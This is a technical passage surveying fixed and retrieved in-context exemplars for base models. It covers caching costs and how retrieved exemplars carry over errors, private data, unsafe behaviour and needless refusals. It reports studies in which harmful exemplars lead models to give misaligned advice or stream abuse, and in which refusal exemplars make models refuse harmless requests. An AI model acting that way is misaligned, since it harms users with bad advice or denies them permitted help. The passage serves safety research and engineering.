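A developer can divide expected queries into groups, such as coding, creative writing and medical advice, and prepare a fixed set for each. The software compares each new query with the centre of every group and uses the set for the nearest one. Caching twenty sets as long as URIAL would take about 11 GB on Llama-2-7B and 2.7 GB on Llama-3.1-8B.

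This adds no approximation to the model's computation, since each set is an ordinary prefix, but the exemplars may be less relevant to the request. A request for a poem about the elements would get the creative-writing set, which may contain no chemistry, and a query near the boundary between categories could get the wrong set altogether. It is unclear how much this reduces accuracy, because direct tests on open-ended requests seem to be missing.

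Filling each set with very similar exemplars is probably a mistake. When Xiao, Li and colleagues grouped exemplars into blocks by similarity instead of at random, average accuracy fell from 82.7% to 76.4%. Swapping 10% of the exemplars between blocks raised it to 81.0%.

#### A fixed set with a few retrieved exemplars

The other arrangement puts a large fixed set first and a few retrieved exemplars after it, just before the query. In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 retrieved exemplars and between 30 and 180 cached ones. They chose the cached exemplars either at random or by clustering the test queries and taking exemplars near the cluster centres.

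If all exemplars have the same length and the user's query is short, the saving is easy to work out. Let n be the total number of exemplars and s the number that change. The model reads s new exemplars instead of n, and each of them attends to a prompt of up to n exemplars, so:

cost of the mixed prompt / cost of a fully retrieved prompt ≈ s / n

With 20 retrieved exemplars, the ratio is 20/50 = 0.4 for a prompt of 50 exemplars and 20/200 = 0.1 for a prompt of 200. These ratios agree with the savings of about twofold and tenfold that Golchin and colleagues report. They calculated those savings from the computation that attention requires and did not time the models.

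The mixed prompts matched full retrieval on the tasks where full retrieval did best, and beat it on a test of reasoning between sentences and a test of choosing software tools. On the tool test, retrieved exemplars alone did no better than no exemplars, while random exemplars helped and the mixture helped most. The experiments used two Gemini models, neither a base model, and did not test open-ended conversation.

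For a base model, the same idea would mean caching URIAL and adding one retrieved exemplar. Reading a 300-token exemplar takes 4.2 × 10¹² operations, a tenth of what Han's prompt requires and about as many as writing the answer. The exemplar must come after URIAL, because the server couldn't reuse the cached URIAL prompt if the exemplar came first.

### A long fixed prompt instead of retrieval

Choosing relevant exemplars matters when a prompt can hold only a few. If it can hold hundreds, even a fixed random set may include something relevant to most queries, and the server can cache that set. Whether this makes retrieval unnecessary depends on the task.

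In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) compared random exemplars with BM25 retrieval as the prompt grew. On Banking-77, where the model sorts customers' messages into 77 categories, retrieval's lead fell from 51.5 points with one exemplar to 4.9 with 1,500. The table shows results for the original Llama-2-7B, which can read about 4,000 tokens, and a further-trained version that can read 80,000. Each prompt contains as many exemplars as the experiment allowed.

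| Dataset | 4,000 tokens, random | 4,000 tokens, retrieved | 80,000 tokens, random | 80,000 tokens, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking-77 | 56.4 | 92.4 | 88.0 | 93.0 |
| Clinic-150 | 60.9 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 93.8 |
| TREC-fine (50 types of question) | 61.4 | 78.8 | 77.2 | 81.4 |
| SAMSum (summarising chats) | 79.8 | 80.0 | 81.2 | 80.7 |

The long random prompt closes most of the gap, but on Banking-77 and TREC-fine it still does worse than a short retrieved prompt. Bertsch and colleagues report a penalty of at most 5 points for using one random set with the longest prompts, but the penalty was larger for some other models, reaching 9.1 points on TREC-fine with Mistral-7B. On SAMSum, the only task where the model writes its own text, retrieval made almost no difference at either length.

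Even after the server has cached the long prompt, the model has to use the prompt's keys and values for every token it writes. At 80,000 tokens, they take about 42 GB on Llama-2-7B, three times as much memory as the model's weights. The order of exemplars in a long prompt can also reduce accuracy. With 1,169 exemplars, grouping them by label lowered accuracy on Clinic-150 by 25.7 points.

Baek, Lee and colleagues found even less benefit from choosing exemplars in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024). They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B on 18 datasets covering translation, summarisation, reasoning and classification. Retrieval was significantly better than random selection in only 5 of 54 comparisons, and choosing for diversity was significantly better in 7. Retrieval did help when the prompt contained only a few exemplars.

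A random set of exemplars seems to cover most of the variety in a dataset soon as it grows. In one comparison, the embeddings of 64 exemplars spanned more than 80% of the volume spanned by the whole dataset in almost every case. Adding exemplars didn't always help, though. In summarisation, where each exemplar is long, scores eventually fell as the prompt filled up.

More recent results support long fixed prompts, but selecting exemplars can still help. In Golchin and colleagues' tests, random exemplars performed nearly as well as retrieved ones on three of four datasets, but they still lagged on TREC's 50 question types, even with 200 exemplars. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) improves the fixed set itself. It uses a small model to find exemplars whose average training signal resembles that of the whole dataset, and the chosen set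 outperforms a random one on larger models too. The server can cache this set like any other fixed set, so selecting it adds no computation to each query.

Long prompts work unusually well for most of these tasks because the range of answers is limited. A set of 1,500 banking messages will probably include all 77 categories several times, but no set of that size can cover every subject a user might ask an assistant about. An assistant may not need such coverage, though, since gains in instruction following level off at 10 to 30 exemplars. Caching 30 exemplars of 300 tokens each would take 4.7 GB on Llama-2-7B and 1.2 GB on Llama-3.1-8B, so a developer with enough memory has a practical alternative to retrieval without an 80,000-token prompt.

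## How retrieved exemplars carry over errors and unsafe behaviour

With retrieval, exemplars go into the prompt without anyone reading them first. If a stored answer is wrong, rude or dangerous, the model may write something similar. The model may also fail to refuse a dangerous request if none of the retrieved exemplars shows how to refuse it.

The first fault is import, where exemplars make an answer worse than it would have been without them. The second is failure to supply, where they leave bad behaviour in place that better exemplars would have corrected. Let s(q, E) be the safety score of the answer to query q with exemplars E. Write R for the retrieved set, F for a good fixed set and ∅ for no exemplars:

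- Import: s(q, R) < s(q, ∅)
- Failure to supply: s(q, ∅) ≤ s(q, R) < s(q, F)

The difference matters because deleting bad answers from the pool can prevent import, but it can't add a refusal that was never there.

### Which fault the safety scores show

In Lin and colleagues' test, the average safety score was 1.57 with no exemplars, 2.17 with retrieved exemplars and 4.29 with URIAL. Retrieved exemplars therefore made the model slightly safer on average, and their score was low because they failed to supply examples of safe behaviour.

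The averages could still hide individual queries where the model carried over errors or unsafe behaviour from the exemplars. The scale starts at 1, so the score could have fallen by at most 0.57 from its level without exemplars. A model that already complies with most harmful requests can't get much worse, so harmful requests are a poor test of carry-over. It is easier to detect on questions the model would otherwise have answered well.

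### What an insult request retrieved

A risky request tends to resemble other risky requests, so retrieval fills the prompt with those requests and their answers. The model may then follow the pattern, whether the answers were refusals or harmful instructions.

In one case Han describes in detail, the user asked for a brutal "roast" with swearing. These were the five closest requests in the pool.

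| Rank | Stored request | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tell a dirty joke | Refusal |
| 2 | List the materials and steps for cursing a person | Refusal |
| 3 | Pretend to be a cat that can only meow | Ordinary answer |
| 4 | Help to create a character with superpowers | Ordinary answer |
| 5 | Act as a Linux terminal | Ordinary answer |

The last three exemplars have little to do with insults, but they all contain the words "I want", as the user's request did. The pool contained the two refusals because GPT-3.5 had written its answers. If a less cautious model had written those answers, the same search could have put a dirty joke and instructions for a curse in the prompt.

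Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B each refused in some answers and insulted the user in others. The 13B model's insults were fairly mild, while the 70B model produced a long stream of abuse. Han conjectures that the models behaved inconsistently because their exemplars were inconsistent, and suggests a larger and more fine-grained pool might help.

This explanation is plausible but untested. Han sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.7, so some variation is normal. The two refusals were also the last examples before the user's request, and the models still didn't refuse reliably. None of the five stored requests asked for an insult, so the models probably had no insult to copy. At most, the three ordinary answers showed an assistant doing what the user asked.

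One could test the conjecture by generating answers with only the two refusals in the prompt, then with only the three ordinary answers, and then with no exemplars. If the model refused less often with the ordinary answers than with no exemplars, the ordinary answers would be importing unsafe behaviour. But base models rarely refuse on their own, so it seems more likely that the exemplars failed to supply the refusal behaviour.

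### Copying from a close match

The clearest evidence that exemplars carry over errors comes from classification. *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested two base models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), on labelling product reviews as positive or negative. One exemplar in the prompt was the same review the model had to label, with either the correct label or the wrong one. The table shows how often the model gave the same label as that exemplar.

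| Label on the identical exemplar | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Wrong | 73.9% | 81.7% |

In a separate test with random, correctly labelled exemplars, GPT-J labelled 84.4% of these reviews correctly. So it would choose the wrong label about 16% of the time without a copy of the review in its prompt, and a single mislabelled copy seems to raise the error rate to 73.9%.

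This matters even when exemplars aren't identical. With random exemplars, GPT-J did about as well with random labels as with correct ones, which agrees with Min and colleagues' earlier finding that labels hardly matter. With the nearest exemplars, random labels clearly lowered its accuracy. A developer who retrieves close matches therefore needs exemplars with more accurate answers than one who picks them at random.

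Lyu and colleagues also built exemplars from a large collection of unlabelled text by giving each sentence a random label. The table shows GPT-J's average accuracy with one of their two scoring methods.

| Exemplars | Six tasks with similar text in the collection | Three tasks without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 51.3 |
| Random sentences | 60.7 | 62.9 |
| Nearest sentences | 58.5 | 56.3 |
| Sentences next to the nearest ones, with reworded labels | 65.8 | 67.7 |

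In the first column, the nearest sentences did worse than no exemplars, which meets the definition of import. In the second column, they helped, but less than random sentences did. The harm was less consistent under the other scoring method, where the nearest sentences did slightly better than random ones on the first group of tasks.

The last row shows two ways to reduce copying. The software uses the sentence next to each match in the original text instead of the match itself, because that sentence is usually on a similar subject but less close to the query. It also labels the exemplars with different words from those the model has to choose between, such as "good" when the choices are "great" and "terrible". Neither method suits an assistant very well, because an assistant's exemplars are supposed to provide wording and content worth imitating.

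In an assistant, the equivalent of a mislabelled review might be a stored answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine. The classification results suggest that such an answer is most dangerous when it is the best match for the user's question. They don't show how often a model would repeat a false sentence, because the models only chose between a few labels.

### Similar questions with wrong solutions

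An exemplar can also pass on a mistake in reasoning. Auto-CoT, which clusters questions to build reasoning prompts, uses solutions written by a model, and some of them are wrong. When wrong exemplars resemble the new question, the model tends to repeat their mistakes. *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced Auto-CoT, calls this "misleading by similarity".

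The wrong solutions tend to fall in particular clusters, which makes retrieval risky. Suppose there are eight clusters, and half of the solutions in one of them are wrong while the rest of the pool is correct. Auto-CoT takes one exemplar from each cluster, so at most one of the eight is wrong. If a question belongs to the cluster with the errors, retrieval might take all eight exemplars from it, and on average four of them would be wrong.

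According to the paper, one or two wrong exemplars out of eight don't reduce overall accuracy. But they could reduce accuracy on the few questions that resemble them without noticeably changing the overall score. The paper also says that if all the errors lie in one cluster, the chance of getting eight correct exemplars is above 87.5%. This doesn't follow, because the assumption only guarantees that at least seven are correct. In the example above, the chance of getting eight is 50%.

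*Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought* (2024) introduces ECHO, a method that revises model-written solutions over several rounds before using them as exemplars. The experiment compared eight random exemplars, eight from different clusters and eight from the question's own cluster. Unlike Auto-CoT, ECHO improved as the exemplars became more alike, although very similar ones risked overfitting after a single round. Revision may correct some of the errors before they reach the prompt, which would make similarity less harmful. Both methods deal with reasoning problems, where an answer is right or wrong, so their results provide little evidence about tone or safety.

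### Errors and private details in a large pool

Even a small share of bad answers can affect many prompts. If a share e of the pool is bad and each prompt contains k exemplars, the chance that a prompt includes at least one bad exemplar is:

1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

If 1% of the stored answers are bad, the chance that a prompt contains at least one is 3% with three exemplars and 9% with nine, which is about as many as Han's prompts contained. If 5% are bad, the chance with nine exemplars is 37%. These figures assume that errors are spread evenly. If errors cluster around certain subjects, most users' prompts will contain none and a few will contain several.

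An error in a fixed set affects every user, so someone is likely to notice it quickly, and the developer can correct it with one edit. In a pool of 800,000 exemplars, an error can remain for a long time because it affects only the users whose queries are similar enough to retrieve it.

A pool made from real conversations can also contain names, addresses or medical details. Retrieval increases the risk of exposing them because it selects the closest match. A question about a rare illness could retrieve a conversation with the one earlier user who described having it, and the model might then repeat that person's details to a stranger. Lyu and colleagues' results show how strong copying can be, but not how often a model would copy names or addresses.

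The remedy is to remove such details from both the queries and the answers before building the index, since the model reads both. A developer who replaces names with placeholders should check the output, because the model may copy the placeholders. Using invented names instead would avoid this.

### When bad exemplars affect unrelated answers

Some models trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as reckless financial advice, also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Exemplars can cause it too, without any change to the weights.

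Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested how much the carry-over of unsafe behaviour depends on the way harmful answers appear in the prompt. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight harmful answers about finance or extreme sports, either as exemplars or as documents to consult, then asked it 64 questions from a standard test of broad misbehaviour. Another model judged the answers. Across ten different sets of harmful answers, the rate of misaligned answers was 30.0 percentage points higher with exemplars than with documents for finance, and 31.6 points higher for sports. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%.

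Some of the 64 questions touched on money or physical risk, so Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 35 that did not. The rates were 28.6% with finance exemplars and 31.4% with sports exemplars, compared with 1.1% and 1.4% with documents. When one user felt isolated after moving abroad, Gemini recommended cutting off the user's existing social support if it had been given harmful exemplars, but suggested learning the language gradually and meeting people if it had been given the same text as documents.

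The effect needs both harmful content and a prompt that presents it as behaviour to continue. The question-and-answer layout alone did not cause it, since the effect disappeared when the prompt described the pairs as negative examples or as somebody else's cases. Documents also produced misaligned answers when the prompt included an instruction to continue in the same style, but only if the documents were harmful.

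Not every model responded this way. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap, Kimi K2.5 showed a weaker effect in one test, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap. Open-weight, instruction-tuned Qwen and Mistral models mostly refused or became incoherent, even with 128 exemplars. All of these are chat or instruction-tuned models, so we can't infer from the results how often a base model would spread a narrow fault to other subjects. There is still some reason for concern, because prompts for base models nearly always present exemplars as behaviour to continue, which is how they get the model to answer.

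Liu and colleagues also tested retrieval from a pool with equal numbers of harmful and safe documents. Harmful ones made up 26% of the retrieved documents on finance and 46% of those on sports. When the prompt told Gemini to continue the documents' style, 18.8% of its on-topic answers about finance and 54.5% of those about sports were unsafe. When the prompt presented the documents as neutral evidence, the rates were 1.0% and 2.6%. With the finance documents, only 4.5% of answers to the full set of 64 questions were misaligned, which was not significantly different from zero. Bad answers on the same subject therefore look like the more immediate risk in a partly contaminated pool.

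Safe exemplars don't reliably offset harmful ones in the same prompt. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) found that adding harmless exemplars to harmful ones made two safety-tuned models refuse harmful requests more often and another refuse them slightly less often.

### Cleaning the pool

Errors and unsafe behaviour are easiest to keep out of retrieved exemplars by removing or correcting bad answers before the index is built, but the size of the pool makes this difficult. A person can read URIAL's whole 671-word prompt in about three minutes. Reading Lin and colleagues' 800,000 pairs at one minute each would take about 13,300 hours, or more than six years of full-time work.

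A developer can read a random sample instead. If n pairs contain no bad answer, then with 95% confidence the share of bad answers in the whole pool is below roughly:

3 / n

| Pairs read, none bad | Upper limit on the share | Bad pairs that could remain in 800,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 8,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 800 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 80 |

The sample only gives an upper bound on the number of bad pairs. Finding them takes an automatic filter, usually a classifier or a language model that reads every pair. Suppose 8,000 of the 800,000 pairs are bad, and the filter catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the good pairs. It would miss 400 bad pairs and throw out 7,920 good ones. Many of the good pairs thrown out would probably deal with medicine, crime or sex, where the assistant most needs examples of careful answers.

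Deleting a bad pair can also leave the pool without a relevant example. If the pool loses its only example of a request for poison, the retriever will match the next such request to the nearest harmless question, perhaps one about cleaning products, with a helpful answer. It is better to keep the dangerous query and replace its answer with a refusal.

One advantage of retrieval is that after a bad answer, the developer can look up the few exemplars in the prompt and often see what went wrong. Han points out that this can reveal unsuitable data or a subject that the pool doesn't cover. The retrieval records also show which exemplars the software retrieves most often, so a developer with little time can check those first.

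### Retrieving safe answers on purpose

If retrieval fails to supply safe answers, the remedy is to add them to the pool it searches. In *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023) built a pool of about 42,000 short conversations in which someone says something offensive or harmful and receives a constructive objection. For each new remark, the software retrieved similar conversations and placed them before it in the prompt. The models tested included the base models OPT and LLaMA.

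The table shows results for OPT-6.7B on DiaSafety, a collection of remarks that tend to provoke unsafe replies. A classifier measured the safety of the replies, and GPT-3.5 Turbo compared their general quality. The last column gives each method's average win rate.

| Method | Safe replies | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 57.8% | 42.9% |
| Ten retrieved safe exemplars | 77.6% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuning on safe replies | 74.2% | 41.9% |
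| Making toxic words less likely (Director) | 79.8% | 43.0% |

Retrieval required no training and was almost as safe as the safest method, and its replies won more comparisons. Human annotators mostly agreed. On DiaSafety, they found OPT-30B's replies more engaging with exemplars in 54% of cases and less engaging in 27%. But on remarks from the same dataset as the pool, they found the replies more engaging without exemplars in 46% of cases and less engaging in 35%.

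The exemplars' similarity to the offensive remark explains only part of the gain in safety. Similar exemplars worked better than random ones on remarks from the pool's own dataset, but BM25 had no clear advantage over random selection on DiaSafety. Any safe exemplars produced a large improvement. Meade and colleagues also shuffled the safe replies among the exemplars, so that each reply was paired with a remark it wasn't written for, and the models' responses were no less safe. The models seem to have learned a general way of responding to offensive remarks more than the right reply to each one.

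The replies were still much less toxic when the pool was cut from 42,000 conversations to ten chosen at random. Each prompt used ten exemplars, so retrieval from this pool amounted to using a fixed set. Every user got the same ten, and only their order could vary, which made little difference in a separate test.

Ordinary conversations also tended to help less than safe ones when used as exemplars, much as Lin and colleagues' retrieved set raised safety only slightly. The study only measured toxicity in replies of at most 64 tokens. Its findings may not apply to refusing to explain how to make a weapon, which is a different task from disagreeing with a racist remark.

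### Keeping safe exemplars in every prompt

A developer who can't rely on the pool can keep one or more safety exemplars in every prompt and add the retrieved ones after them. The server can cache the fixed exemplars, and a prompt with a request for insults would always include at least one example of a refusal.

The evidence for combining a cached safety exemplar with retrieved exemplars is indirect. One refusal may not be enough, since Hua and colleagues' plain fixed set included a safety exemplar and still scored badly for safety. Caching also puts the safety exemplar at the start of the prompt, while the retrieved ones are closest to the query, where some attention heads give exemplars more weight. Meade and colleagues found that order made little difference, but all of their exemplars were safe, so they didn't test how order affects conflicting exemplars. Placing the refusal last might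 work better, but the server could then no longer cache it.

Another option is to retrieve only from a small pool that someone has read in full. A person can check 16 exemplars, the pool size that Singla and colleagues used, in less than an hour, so import becomes much less likely. Failure to supply can still happen, because a harmful request may not retrieve a refusal. Hua and colleagues' retrieved set scored poorly for safety even though half of the requests in its small pool were unsafe.

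The developer can also fall back on the fixed set F when nothing in the pool is close enough to the query. With a similarity threshold τ, the rule is:

- Use the retrieved set if the highest similarity is at least τ.
- Otherwise, use F.

To choose τ, a developer can answer a sample of queries with both the fixed and the retrieved sets, sort the results by similarity and find the similarity below which the fixed set does better. This value depends on the encoder, so the developer has to repeat the test after changing the encoder.

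This rule would keep irrelevant exemplars out of the prompt, but it would not stop the model from copying retrieved answers, which it does most when the match is close. A stored query that nearly duplicates the new one easily passes the threshold even if its answer is wrong, so the answers to the closest matches most need checking.

### The price in needless refusals

Retrieved exemplars can carry over needless refusals as well as harmful behaviour. "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" share the word "shoot" and a sentence pattern, so the question about photos may retrieve an exemplar that contains a refusal. The model may then copy the refusal instead of answering.

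Harmful text in a prompt can also trigger refusals in safety-trained models. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gave two instruction-tuned models harmless questions along with three to seven retrieved documents, some of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the questions and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. The study used documents rather than exemplars, and a base model has no trained refusals to trigger, so it would have to learn to refuse from its prompt.

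In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) measured this on base models. They added two exemplars about harmful requests to a three-exemplar version of URIAL's prompt. The two added answers came in three forms: a bare refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", an explanation of why the request is harmful, or both. The table shows the share of requests that each model answered. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests, so low figures are better. XSTest-Safe and OKTest contain harmless requests that sound harmful, so high figures are better.

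| Model and form of the added answers | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest-Safe | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal only | 6% | 1% | 58% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, explanation only | 6% | 6% | 81% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 4% | 3% | 52% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, refusal only | 0% | 1% | 52% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, explanation only | 0% | 4% | 72% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, both | 0% | 4% | 49% | 48% |

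With both parts, the models failed to answer about a third to a half of the harmless requests, counting partial refusals as failures. Without the refusal sentence, they answered 19 to 29 percentage points more of these requests, and their responses to harmful ones changed little. The comparison has no version without the two added exemplars, so it doesn't show how many needless refusals the exemplars caused in total.

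The refusal sentence seems to make the model react to alarming words. Kim and Kim tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on answers that explained the harm, with a refusal sentence added only where the request contained a chosen word. When that word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88%. Explanations that named the particular request caused fewer needless refusals than general ones. Both results come from fine-tuning and may not hold as strongly for exemplars.

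Huang and colleagues' test of GPT-4's answers in URIAL suggests that leaving out the refusal may be less safe in other prompts. Kim and Kim kept URIAL's original three exemplars in every condition, so any refusal among them stayed in the prompt. Their result supports adding explanations to a set like URIAL, but it doesn't show that a set with no refusal would be as safe.

To estimate roughly how the choice of wording matters in practice, suppose 1,000 requests include 10 harmful ones and 50 harmless ones that sound harmful, and Llama-3.1-8B answers these two groups at its rates for MaliciousInstruct and XSTest-Safe, respectively.

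| Form of the added answers | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and explanation | 0.3 | 24 |
| Explanation only | 0.6 | 9.5 |

Dropping the refusal sentence would give users about 48 more useful answers for each additional harmful one. That may be worthwhile if the harmful answers are insults, but probably not if they are instructions for a weapon.
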